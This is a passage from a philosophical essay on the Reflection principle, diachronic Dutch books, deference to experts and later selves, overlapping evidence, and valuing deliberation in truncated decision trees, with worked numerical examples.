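If her credence does rise, the bookie offers a third bet, which wins her $10 on heads and loses her $90 on tails. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the credences she has when the offer comes, so she has no objection to any of them. Her results are, in dollars:

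| | Credence rises, then heads | Credence rises, then tails | Credence doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Side bet | +32 | +32 | −8 |
| Later bet | +10 | −90 | no bet |
| Total | −8 | −8 | −8 |

In effect, Ann sells a $100 ticket on heads for $50 and, if her credence rises, buys it back for $90. This $40 loss has a probability of 0.2, and the side bet spreads it evenly over all the outcomes.

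Van Fraassen's later paper has a version without bets. A boy trades three marbles for one block, at a time when he values a block at three marbles. He knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks, and will then give nine blocks to get the three marbles back. The two trades leave him eight blocks poorer, though he regards each as fair when he makes it. But by then van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on Dutch books, because they depend on a model of decisions that may be too simple.

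The guarantee also requires the bookie to know, without any possibility of error, whether the agent's credence has changed, as Rescorla (2023) points out in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose Ann's credence rises to 0.9 but the bookie fails to notice and doesn't offer the third bet. If the coin then lands tails, she is $82 ahead. Rescorla argues that giving the bookie all of Ann's knowledge wouldn't rule out such errors, because people make mistakes about their own credences too. For example, a defence attorney may think his client is probably guilty but have convinced himself that he doesn't think so.

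This shows that violating Reflection doesn't lead to a sure loss, but most of the danger remains. By Ann's present credences, a bookie who notices nine out of ten rises in her credence will still take $7.20 from her on average. Van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023) responds to Rescorla's weaker notion of sure loss and weaker assumptions about self-knowledge.

### Drugs, forgetting and a persuasive magician

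Most philosophers reject Reflection as a general requirement because of counterexamples, which Briggs collects. In one from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require someone who is certain she will take it before tomorrow to be 99% confident now that she can fly.

Forgetting causes similar trouble for Reflection. William Talbott imagines someone eating spaghetti who expects to forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require her to be only 10% confident that she is eating spaghetti, even though the plate is in front of her.

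An agent can even lose confidence without forgetting anything. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the trip with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain path can see where he is, but he knows that on arrival he will think the two routes equally likely, because he would remember mountains either way.

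In Patrick Maher's example, a listener is 90% confident that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed. She knows that Persi is eloquent enough to make her certain of whatever he reports. Reflection would require her current confidence in heads, given that he will convince her the coin landed heads, to be 100%.

Reflection is the wrong rule for an agent with any positive credence that one of these mishaps will happen, even if it is unlikely and never happens. But expecting to change one's mind isn't itself a mishap. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis and knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. Briggs holds that she should already have those doubts if she expects them to rest on true evidence that isn't misleading.

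### Self-doubt and incoherence

If Reflection is wrong, the Dutch book argument for it must be flawed, and Lewis's similar argument for conditionalisation might be too. Christensen responds by rejecting all diachronic Dutch book arguments. They expose a conflict between beliefs held at different times, which on this view is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs finds this too permissive, because inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to cohere more than two strangers do.

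Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true, but someone who believes that she holds two contradictory beliefs is only doubting herself, and she may have good evidence for it. To tell the two apart, Briggs takes the bets an agent would make given its actual credences and considers how those same bets would pay in other possible situations, including ones where its credences differ. Incoherent credences lead to a set of bets that loses money in every possible situation.

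Suppose Ann updates perfectly after all. Her credence stays at 0.5, so she makes only the first two bets and loses $8. But if her credence had risen, those two bets alone would have paid −$18 or +$82. The Dutch book therefore shows that Ann doubts herself, not that she is incoherent. By contrast, if an agent actually fails to conditionalise and can't be mistaken about its evidence, the bets in Lewis's argument lose in every situation compatible with what it has learned. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) similarly holds that violating Reflection isn't irrational in itself, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually go through with a change of opinion that would violate it.

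Briggs's reply seems right, and the example gives a further reason for accepting it. Ann could escape the Dutch book by obeying Reflection. But her present credence in heads, on the supposition that she will become 0.9 confident of it, would then have to be 0.9. She would therefore be willing to risk $90 to win $10 on a fair coin, in a bet that goes ahead only if she becomes that confident. The bet has a 0.2 probability of going ahead and loses $40 on average when it does, so its average loss overall is $8. She would have replaced a certain loss of $8 with an average loss of $8, and would also have an unreasonable credence about the coin. The loss comes from the later error she expects, and changing her present credences to match that error doesn't prevent it.

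### Correcting for expected errors

Hardly anyone is certain of conditionalising, so Qualified Reflection hardly ever applies. Briggs offers a second principle, Distorted Reflection, for everyone else:

p(A | p₁(A) = r) = r − D_r.

The correction term D_r is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. To calculate it, the agent lists the ways in which it could come to have credence r. Each way, W, combines a possible piece of evidence with the fact that the later credence is r. Then

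D_r = Σ_W [r − p(A | W)] · p(W) / p(p₁(A) = r).

The bracketed term is the error in each case, and the rest of the formula weights that error by how likely the case is, given a later credence of r. If the agent expects to be underconfident, D_r is negative.

In the magician's case, r is 1. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing and happens to be right, and a 5% chance that he is guessing and wrong. So p(A | W) is 0.95. The listener thinks it 50% likely that he will report heads and convince her, which gives

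D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05.

On the supposition that she will become certain of heads, her present credence in heads should be 0.95.

Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but she will believe him either way. A quick report of heads has a probability of 0.05 and deserves a credence of 0.5. A slow one has a probability of 0.45 and deserves full belief. The correction is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. Her present credence is the same whether she expects a small error every time or a large error one time in ten.

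For LSQ, the correction is 0.99 minus the person's present credence that she can fly, provided that no evidence she might get could support the later belief and that having the belief is no sign of its truth. Subtracting this correction from 0.99 gives her present credence, so she ignores the prediction. Ann's correction is 0.4 when r is 0.9 and −0.4 when r is 0.1. Present credence equals expected future credence whenever the corrections average out to zero, as Ann's do, but Reflection requires D_r to be zero for each r.

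Even a zero correction doesn't always mean the agent is reliable. Briggs notes that an agent may expect to make severe errors without knowing in which direction. If the possible errors cancel at some value of r, the agent will satisfy Reflection there because it lacks information about its own faults.

### Better informed, or impaired

*Distorted Reflection* treats forgetting and drunkenness alike, as departures from conditionalising, but Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates them. An agent treats a weather forecaster as an expert if it defers both to her information and to her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. Reflection amounts to treating one's later self as an expert.

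Someone can defer to a forecaster's judgement while knowing something she doesn't. Suppose she gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about it. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If X is the extra information and p′ is the adviser's credence function, then

p(A | the adviser has p′) = p′(A | X).

This rule handles the spaghetti case when applied to one's later self. The diner's later self will be 10% confident that she had spaghetti, but would be almost certain of it given what the diner sees and tastes now.

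The rule that present belief should match expected future belief needs a separate change for agents who lose track of time. Suppose someone without a watch is 50% confident that a train will come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes with no train, she won't know whether the hour has passed, so her confidence will have fallen to, say, 40%. This expected drop gives her no reason to lower her confidence now. Elga proposes that she instead match the credence she would have after 55 minutes if she also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

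Extra information does not make up for bad judgement. Elga gives the example of Bob, who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive well. Bob should defer to his midnight self only partly, if at all. Elga thinks full deference to anyone is rarely reasonable. Someone who hears that a weather forecaster expects snow should expect snow too, but if she expects it to rain eggplants, they should conclude that she has gone mad. If they learn that they will believe this themselves, they should conclude the same about their future self. So even when an agent can reasonably trust its later self in general, it should usually accept in advance only conclusions within some sensible range, and it has to set that range using its present judgement.

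### Knowing one's own credences

The derivation of Reflection assumed that the agent knows her present credences exactly. Suppose the patient is certain that she will conditionalise but can't tell whether her credence in infection, conditional on a positive result, is 0.6 or 0.7. If someone tells her that the result will be positive and that her later credence will be 0.6, she learns that her conditional credence is 0.6. Reflection then holds only if she regards 0.6 as the right credence, given that it is her conditional credence.

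Bronfman objects that the intuitive argument for Reflection is about reasoning well and gaining information, and that perfect access to one's own beliefs seems to play no part in it. He replaces the assumption of perfect access with one of self-trust, which is formally weaker and so covers more agents. He argues that self-trust also leads to a better version of the intuitive argument.

Trust in one's present credences is still a substantial assumption. Rescorla discusses a related principle called Self-Respect, which is Reflection with no time gap:

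p(A | p(A) = r) = r.

An agent with perfect access to its own credences satisfies this condition automatically. An agent that is unsure of its credences may not satisfy it, and Rescorla argues that it doesn't have to. In an example he takes from Sherrilyn Roush, a witness to a crime has strong evidence that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Supposing that she is 95% confident that John did it, she can reasonably think it less than 95% likely that he did. So a derivation of Reflection that starts from self-trust assumes that the agent already trusts its present self, and extends that trust to its later self.

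### Whether Reflection gives a reason for trust

Spohn (2023) describes Haim Gaifman's reading of Reflection, on which the later self counts as an expert for the agent exactly when the agent's present credences satisfy the formula. The advice to trust experts is then a tautology, because an expert is by definition someone the agent can trust. Spohn thinks giving up Reflection has considerable philosophical drawbacks.

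The principles that survive the counterexamples all leave open how far an agent should trust its future judgements. Qualified Reflection applies only to an agent already certain that it will update correctly. Distorted Reflection is an identity of the probability calculus, and Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes' theorem, but the agent has to supply its own estimates of how it will err. Elga does not say how far one should defer to a given adviser, and thinks this question is as large as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis.

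The same prediction about one's later beliefs can support different conclusions now, depending on whether one already trusts the process that would produce them. In one of Briggs's cases, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university and is 90% confident that its atmosphere would make him believe in God. He should treat that later belief as a sign that God exists if he thinks the university would teach him to notice a kind of evidence he has been missing, but not if he thinks it would corrupt his standards.

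One can criticise van Fraassen's forecaster without knowing whether he is reliable, but the criticism shows only that his evening and morning figures don't fit together. Van Fraassen advises revising the procedures, but the mismatch doesn't show which figure is worse. Reflection is therefore best understood as a description of an agent that trusts its later beliefs and a test of whether its present credences fit that trust, which has to be justified in some other way.

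### Deferring to an ideal self

One way to avoid the counterexamples is to defer to a self that can't be drugged, forgetful or gullible. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes such a principle to make sense of how effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, talk about "the" expected value of a project as though it were an objective fact. Clifton's ideal agent has the same evidence as the real one but is a vastly more powerful reasoner. Write E for the real agent's expectations and E* for the ideal agent's, which the real agent doesn't know. For any two unknown quantities X and Y, Ideal Reflection requires that

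E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

Clifton states it as a comparison because people often can't put a number on an expected value but can still judge that one project is better than another.

This resembles the result that present credence equals expected future credence, except that there the agent gains evidence. Here the evidence stays fixed and only the reasoning improves, so the principle applies directly to a bounded agent that hasn't worked out what its evidence supports. Clifton suggests that, in practice, people might become much less certain about the effects of their actions if they thought about what an ideal reasoner would conclude using hypotheses they have never considered.

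It is hard to say what the ideal agent would be like. Its starting credences and updating rules would have to come from some process of reflection on what they should be, and Clifton cites Joe Carlsmith's argument that probably no single such process is privileged. If several agents have an equal claim to be the ideal one, the real agent's expectations may become indeterminate too.

Even a clear ideal wouldn't show that the agent's actual later self can be trusted. An ideal reasoner outside the door, with the same evidence as the agent, would work out how likely the agent is to misread the clue, and so would value the door at 10q rather than 10. The real agent should then value the door at what it expects that figure to be, and to form that expectation it still needs some evidence about how well it reads clues.

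## How much deference a decision needs

Reflection requires an agent to match an expert's credence exactly. A patient can let a doctor choose their treatment without deferring this much, because they only need to expect the doctor's choices to turn out at least as well as their own. Philosophers have worked out what an agent must think of an expert to expect this, and their results also apply when the expert is the agent's later self.

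### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection fails when the expert is unsure of its own reliability. *Evidence*, by Dorst, gives an example of two colleagues who share the same evidence. One of them, the expert, has judged it correctly. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while her colleague thinks it is equally likely to be either of them. Suppose the colleague learns that the expert, whoever it is, is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, he should be 50% confident too. But Imani is 100% confident, so he must be the expert, and his credence that she is the expert should drop to 0.

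Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that the problem is general. Write π for the agent's credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Reflection then requires

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

for every claim A and every set of credences ρ that the expert might have. Let A be the claim that the expert's credences are ρ. The left-hand side is 1, but the right-hand side is less than 1 if an expert with credences ρ would be unsure that they are the expert's. (Philosophers call such an expert modest too, though not in Neth's sense.) A later self that can't tell exactly what its own credences are is an expert of this kind.

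A popular repair is New Reflection:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

New Reflection is Elga's rule for deferring to a guru, where the guru lacks the information that its own credences are the expert's. It removes the contradiction but permits deference to someone who is always wrong. Dorst imagines Sybil and Phan, exactly one of whom is the expert, and each is 90% confident that it is the other one. An onlooker who is undecided between them satisfies New Reflection, because all three would agree once they learned who the expert was. But whichever of them is the expert is 90% confident of a falsehood. If the onlooker let the expert place an even-money bet for him on who the expert is, he would be certain to lose.

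The onlooker even matches the expert on average, as Ann matched her later self. His credence in "Sybil is the expert" is 0.5, and he expects the expert's credence in it to be 0.5 too.

### Deferring as handing over decisions

Dorst and colleagues propose that an agent defers to an expert if, whatever decision it faces, it would rather use the expert's credences than its own. The utilities are still the agent's. Let S be the strategy of taking whichever option is best by the expert's credences. The agent defers if, for every decision and every available option O,

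E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O).

They call this condition Value. It has the same form as Good's comparison between deciding after an observation and deciding now.

A self-doubting expert can satisfy this condition. Suppose an agent is 50% confident in each of two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert will be 90% confident of a, and if b is true, 80% confident of b. The expert will be closer to the truth than the agent in both cases, so the agent should let the expert make any decision that depends on which is true. Yet the agent expects the expert's confidence in a to average 55%, which differs from its own 50%. Deference therefore doesn't require the agent's confidence to match the average it expects from the expert, and such a match isn't sufficient for deference either.

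The corresponding condition on credences is Total Trust. Write E_P(X) for the expert's estimate of a quantity X, meaning its expected value by the expert's credences. Total Trust requires that

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. For example, on learning that the expert expects at least 5 centimetres of rain, the agent should expect at least 5 centimetres. The quantities include the payoffs of bets and other options. The condition also implies its mirror image, with "at most" in place of "at least".

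The one-sided threshold avoids the problem with Imani. Learning that the expert is exactly 50% confident in her rules out the higher credence, which is the one she has, whereas learning that the expert is at least 50% confident rules out nothing, so her colleague can stay at 50%.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to Value. Suppose Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that the agent's estimate of X, given that the expert's is at least t, is a number a below t. Suppose also that the expert can choose between X and a fixed sum s, which is just below t but greater than a and any estimate below t that the expert might have. The expert will take X if its estimate is at least t, and s otherwise. The agent expects to get a in the first case and s in the second, so it expects to do better by taking s without consulting the expert.

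For the other direction, suppose Total Trust holds but the agent would rather take some option O than let the expert choose. Let S be whatever the expert chooses, and ignore ties between options. The agent's credences then give O − S a positive expected value, so by Total Trust, some credences the expert might have must do so too. Across all the options and all the credences the expert might have, let m be the largest expected advantage over S, and let O* be an option with that advantage. Any credences that give O* an advantage of m must rank it first, since a better option would have an even larger advantage. So whenever the expert's estimate of O* − S is at least m, the expert chooses O*, and the actual difference is zero. The agent's estimate in those cases should therefore be zero, which contradicts Total Trust because Total Trust requires it to be at least m, and m is positive.

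Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if anyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular estimate. Total Trust implies this expectation because adopting an estimate is a decision with accuracy as the utility, so an agent that would hand over every decision to the expert would hand over this one.

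Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a short proof of the equivalence using a measure due to Jason Konek. The measure penalises credences for each gamble that someone holding them would wrongly accept or reject, in proportion to the amount at stake. The agent's expected penalty differs from the expert's only because of gambles on which they might disagree. If Total Trust holds, the agent expects the expert's verdicts on those gambles to be at least as good as its own. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a range of similar gambles, and the agent will expect a lower penalty for itself than for the expert on any measure that gives that range enough weight.

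An agent may expect an expert to be more accurate on average and still have reason not to hand over every decision. In a case from Dorst and colleagues, the agent is 80% confident in the first of three possibilities and 10% confident in each of the others. If the first is true, the expert will be only 60% confident in it and 20% in each of the others. If it is false, the expert will know the truth. The agent expects the expert to have a smaller squared error than its own on every quantity. But the expert will always accept a bet that wins $7 if the first possibility is false and loses $3 if it is true, because the expert will be at least 40% confident that it is false. By the agent's credences, the bet is worth 0.2 × $7 − 0.8 × $3, or −$1.

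### Trusting every proposition is not enough

Dorst had earlier proposed a principle about propositions instead of quantities. Its simple form is

π(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t,

so on learning that the expert is at least 70% confident of rain, the agent should be at least 70% confident too. The full principle, Trust, extends this to credences conditional on any other claim. Dorst proved that Value implies Trust, and that the two are equivalent if the expert's doubts are only about what it should be certain of. He conjectured that they are equivalent in general.

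The conjecture is false. Dorst and colleagues found their counterexample by computer, but another set of credences in their paper shows this with simpler numbers. Suppose a patient thinks three conditions, A, B and C, are equally likely. A doctor's credences will depend on which one the patient has, as follows. The last two columns give a treatment's payoff and the payoff the doctor will expect from it.

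| True condition | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C | Actual payoff | Payoff the doctor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5 | −1/4 |
| B | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1 | 1/8 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −10 | −4 |

The doctor looks trustworthy on every proposition. She always gives the true condition a credence of ½, whereas the patient gives it ⅓. If the patient learns that the doctor is at least ⅜ confident of A, the condition must be A or B, so the patient should be ½ confident of A, which is more than ⅜. Trust also holds for every other proposition and threshold, and for conditional credences.

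But the doctor will give the treatment only if the condition is B, and in that case the treatment does harm. Letting her decide is worth ⅓ × (−1), or −⅓, while refusing the treatment is worth 0. The doctor can't correct the mistake because she isn't sure which row of the table describes her.

The mistake comes from combining her credences in the treatment's expected payoff, which is five times her credence in A, minus her credence in B, minus ten times her credence in C. If the condition is B, her credences in A and C are each acceptable, but together they make the treatment look slightly worthwhile. If she moved 1/16 of her credence from A to C in that case, the patient could trust her with any decision.

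This makes it hard to build general trust out of separate judgements. An agent could confirm that it trusts an expert on each proposition, at every threshold, and still be wrong to let the expert decide. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the doctor passes all of them. The agent would have to consider her estimates of every quantity that a decision might depend on.

Dorst and colleagues give a test that covers all these quantities at once, but it applies to the expert's possible opinions taken together. First, the agent's credences must be a weighted average of the sets of credences the expert might have. Second, each of those sets must be a weighted average of the other possible sets and of the credences the expert would move from that set to on learning that the set was its own. The onlooker's credences about Sybil and Phan pass the first part, but Sybil's and Phan's own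 credences fail the second. To apply the test, an agent must know every opinion the expert might have, and a bounded agent rarely knows this about its later self.

Trusting the expert's separate judgements can still be enough for simple decisions. Suppose the expert must decide whether to accept a bet on a single proposition, and will accept if its credence reaches the break-even probability. If the agent trusts the expert on that proposition, its own credence will be at least the break-even probability given that the expert accepts, and no higher than the break-even probability given that the expert declines, so it will approve of the expert's choice in either case.

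### Trusting a later self on some questions

To apply these results to a later self, let π be the agent's present credences and P its later ones. If the later self will know its own credences exactly, Total Trust on every question is equivalent to Reflection. Total Trust therefore doesn't help Neth's modest agents, whose harmful bets are failures of Value. It does help if the later self may be unsure of its own credences. Dorst and colleagues argue that their kind of deference is also a better requirement than Reflection for what Skyrms called a learning experience.

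Total Trust can also be weaker than Reflection when it covers only some questions. The blog post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose confidence in rain can take four values:

| Alice's confidence in rain | How often she has it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Someone who knows these figures is 40% confident of rain before hearing her forecast. They violate Reflection, because learning that she was 75% confident would make them only 70% confident. But learning that she was at least 75% confident would make them exactly 75% confident. They should let her decide any bet that depends only on whether it rains.

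A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't breaks even at a 72% chance of rain. Alice will accept it when she is 75% confident of rain, a mistake that costs $2 on average. She will also accept it when she is 100% confident, and then win $28. Letting her decide is worth 1/15 × $28 − 1/3 × $2, or $1.20, while someone deciding without her would decline and get nothing. If the bet were called off unless she was exactly 75% confident, only the mistake would remain, and letting her decide would be worth about −67 cents. Neth's harmful bets are called off in the same way, so an agent may be vulnerable to them and still be right to trust its later self on every plain bet about the weather.

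A person could do even better by hearing Alice's forecast and then using their own figure of 70%. This is harder with a later self, who will already believe the 75% figure.

Trust of this limited kind is enough to justify leaving the choice between the two boxes until after the agent has seen the clue. It implies that the probability q of picking the full box is at least ½, since the agent could do that well by choosing now. Trust alone doesn't justify giving up the sure prize of 6, which requires q to exceed 0.6. But if the agent also expects to end up at least 95% confident in one box or the other, trust implies that q is at least 0.95, which justifies giving up the prize without Reflection. The agent therefore needs to know both that it can trust its later judgement and how decisive that judgement will be.

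### When looking makes an agent worse off

An agent that is certain it will conditionalise can still lack Total Trust in its later self if the pieces of evidence it might receive overlap, so that they don't form a partition. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and someone who glances at it can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it points to 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53.

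She can buy either of two tickets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number. Before looking, she thinks all the positions are equally likely, so each ticket is worth 50 cents to her and she would buy neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she becomes ⅔ confident that the number is even and values the "even" ticket at about 67 cents. She buys it and loses 60 cents, because 53 is odd.

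The same thing happens wherever the hand points, because odd numbers always have even neighbours and vice versa. She knows this before she looks, so looking is worth −60 cents to her. If she supposes that she will become at least ⅔ confident that the number is even, she should now be certain, on that supposition, that it is odd.

In principle, she could reason that she gets the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. But she would need to know exactly what her evidence was, and she can't tell that any more precisely than she can read the clock. Good's proof fails here because it requires the probability of learning e to equal the probability that e is true. The claim "52, 53 or 54" has probability 3/60, but she learns exactly that with probability only 1/60.

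Ahmed and Salow consider three objections:

- **People can always tell what their evidence is.** They reply that this is far from obvious, so a theorem that depends on it is no platitude.
- **Nobody can act on credences they can't identify.** They reply with Chrysippus' dog, which smells no quarry on two of three paths and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has one.
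- **A glance would leave her most confident in the middle position.** If she gave it a credence of 0.8, she would buy the winning ticket every time. They reply that looking is still harmful, at suitable ticket prices, if she gives each neighbouring position a credence above ¼.

The last objection limits the example most, because it makes the harm depend on how a person's confidence is actually spread after a glance. Ahmed and Salow are attacking a supposed platitude, so they only need a flat enough spread to be possible. Someone deciding whether to look at a real clock would need to know which spread to expect.

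*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) gives an example that doesn't require people to be so unsure of their evidence. The example satisfies positive introspection, the principle that if someone's evidence establishes a claim, it also establishes that it does so. Dorst shows that Trust implies this principle, which the clock example violates.

A woman is about to look at and smell a wall. She is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. She has ruled out white ordinary wood. If the wall is red sandalwood, she will learn both facts and become certain. If it is white sandalwood, she will learn only that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises her credence in red sandalwood to 0.99/0.995,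 or about 99.5%. If it is red ordinary wood, she will learn only that it is red, which rules out white and raises her credence in red sandalwood by the same amount.

Her credence will therefore rise whatever she finds. Das calls an inquiry biased if it is certain to raise the agent's credence in some claim. Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure 99.25 cents. She now prefers the sure sum, but after examining the wall she will prefer the bet, whatever she finds. By her present credences the bet is worth 99 cents, so she expects to lose a quarter of a cent if she examines the wall before choosing. Das proves that for every biased inquiry, there is some decision the agent should make before inquiring.

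Overlapping evidence isn't always harmful. Suppose the only doubt is whether the wall is red or white under red light. If it is red, she learns that it is, and if it is white, she learns nothing. She can then safely look first, whatever decision she faces. Dorst, following the economist John Geanakoplos, holds that evidence always has this nested structure, meaning that if two possible bodies of evidence don't exclude each other, one includes everything in the other. On this view, the sandalwood case can't arise. Das replies that people's senses can fail independently, and that a trick of the light shouldn't stop someone from learning by smell.

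Another reply is that evidence consists only of how things look and smell. The wall looks and smells the same in all three cases, so she would learn nothing and stay at 99%. Das objects that people can misjudge their own sensations too, as when someone expecting scalding water briefly mistakes cold for hot. He also thinks this view leads to scepticism. An infant seeing a hand for the first time would have evidence only about how it looks, and would need a prior reason to think such appearances are accurate.

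One could also give up conditionalisation for cases like these. Bronfman and Schoenfield, as Ahmed and Salow note, have argued that conditionalisation doesn't maximise expected accuracy when evidence overlaps. Das answers that the woman always rules out at least one way for the wall not to be red sandalwood, so a rule that stopped her confidence from rising would require her to ignore evidence.

These replies disagree about what the woman should believe after examining the wall, but her decision whether to examine it first depends on what she expects to believe. If she expects to become more confident whatever the wall is like, she should choose the sure sum before she goes in, even if each of her later beliefs would be reasonable.

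Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing Good's theorem with Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question if it can do so freely. The woman at the clock should gladly let a machine that senses the hand's exact position buy whichever ticket, "odd" or "even", matches the number, since she would gain 40 cents every time. If she looks for herself, her choice will still depend on the hand's position, but she will choose wrongly every time.

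## Valuing a state before the plan is finished

The woman at the clock could list all 60 positions of the hand and what she would do after seeing each one. Most decisions have too many possibilities to list this way. A chess player can't follow every line of play to its end, so she looks a few moves ahead and judges how good each resulting position is. Her backward induction has to start from those judgements instead of from the game's final outcomes.

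### Cutting the tree short

Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, analyses rational choice in truncated decision trees. In the full tree, backward induction gives every node n a value v(n). A bounded agent cuts off everything after certain nodes and assigns each such node x a number γ̂(x), called its subjective evaluation. This number estimates v(x), the expected utility the agent would have calculated at x if it had been able to complete the backward induction. The agent then solves the smaller tree as though these estimates were final outcomes.

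In chess, every position has an objective value, which is 1 if White wins with best play on both sides, −1 if Black wins, and 0 if the game is drawn. Hammond notes that players can calculate this value only when one side can force a result within a few moves, or when at most seven pieces remain and a published database lists perfect play. Otherwise they have to estimate it, for example with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the position, choosing moves partly at random, and averages the results.

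In a 2026 revision of the paper, Hammond describes a cycle in which the agent makes a decision, discards the branches of its truncated tree that it can no longer reach, uses the freed resources to extend the rest, and then decides again. Each estimate made where the tree is cut off therefore stands in for thinking the agent expects to do later.

Even a careful agent's later thinking can go wrong. Playing the computer program Deep Fritz in 2006, the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. He had calculated the line five moves earlier, and he said afterwards that he had rechecked it after every move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixated on an earlier plan and failed to revise his model of the game. If so, the rechecking added little, because each check started from the same mistaken picture of the board.

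Hammond's case for maximising expected utility carries over to truncated trees because γ̂(x) plays the same role in the axioms as the utility of any other outcome. The axioms allow it to be any number. In the example of the door and the two boxes, an agent that values the door at 9 and goes through is rational in this sense, as is one that values it at 3 and takes the sure prize of 6. Hammond acknowledges this limit and says that full rationality would also require the evaluations to be "normatively justified", but leaves open what would justify them.

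Hammond defines γ̂(x) as an estimate of what the agent would get from the best possible later choices, but the agent's later self will be bounded too and may not make them. A chess position that is a certain win for someone who can find forty precise moves in a row may be worth less to an ordinary player than a small advantage she knows how to use. Simulations with random moves can instead undervalue a state, as Ke's decision maker did by treating her later choices as random. Hammond remarks elsewhere in the paper that an agent should care about its current expectation of how valuable the decision will turn out to have been. This suggests a better target for the estimates, because that expectation takes the later self's mistakes into account.

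### The value of thinking longer

An agent can also extend its tree before making the first decision. In Hammond's example, an agency is considering whether to deepen a village well. After a first analysis, it realises that the deeper well might draw water from under neighbouring villages, so it has to decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey. A chess player who wonders whether to examine one more line faces the same kind of decision about her own thinking.

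Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, analyses such decisions by applying the value of information to thought, an idea that goes back to Good. Let U_i be the utility of action i, let o range over the possible results of a computation C, and let c be the cost of carrying it out. The value of the computation is

Σ_o P(o) · max_i E(U_i | o) − c − max_i E(U_i).

This is the expected utility of thinking and then acting, minus that of acting now.

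In one of Icard's examples, a scientist must tell the authorities whether roads will ice over, and thinks ice is as likely as not. Reporting ice is worth 15 if she is right and −20 if she is wrong, and reporting no ice is worth 10 or −25. If she reports ice straight away, she expects −2.5. She could first run a simulation, which costs 2.5 and gives the right answer 75% of the time. This raises her expectation to 1.25. An exact calculation costs the same and is right 90% of the time, but there is only a 40% chance that it is feasible. She can find out whether it is for a further cost of 1. Her best strategy is to find out, then do the exact calculation if she can and the simulation if she can't, which is worth

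0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 − 1 = 2.35.

(Icard gives lower values for the simulation and for this strategy because of slips in the arithmetic, but the best strategy is the same.)

The scientist knows how often each method gives the right answer. A deliberating agent similarly needs to estimate how reliable its own conclusions are, and this estimate enters the formula through the term E(U_i | o). As in Good's proof, the estimate the agent later acts on must match its present estimate conditional on o.

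To secure this, Icard adapts a condition from Skyrms that the agent's present probabilities for the utility of each action should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after thinking. A match on average is too weak a requirement, as it was for Ann and the gambler's fallacy. Suppose the agent can see the clue to the two boxes and expects that an hour's thought will leave it 95% confident of one box or the other, with equal chances. Its present credence of 50% matches the average, so the condition holds whether the hour's thought is excellent or worthless. If the agent trusts its future confidence, it will value the hour at 4.5, the difference between 9.5 and 5, even if its conclusions are no better than guesses and the hour is worth nothing.

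Rough estimates of the value of thinking can still be useful in practice. Icard reports that computer scientists usually sort computations into types and learn from experience how much each type tends to help. Such estimates routinely violate the averaging condition, but Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used them in a program for the board game Othello that searched thirteen times as efficiently as the standard method.

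### Deciding how long to decide

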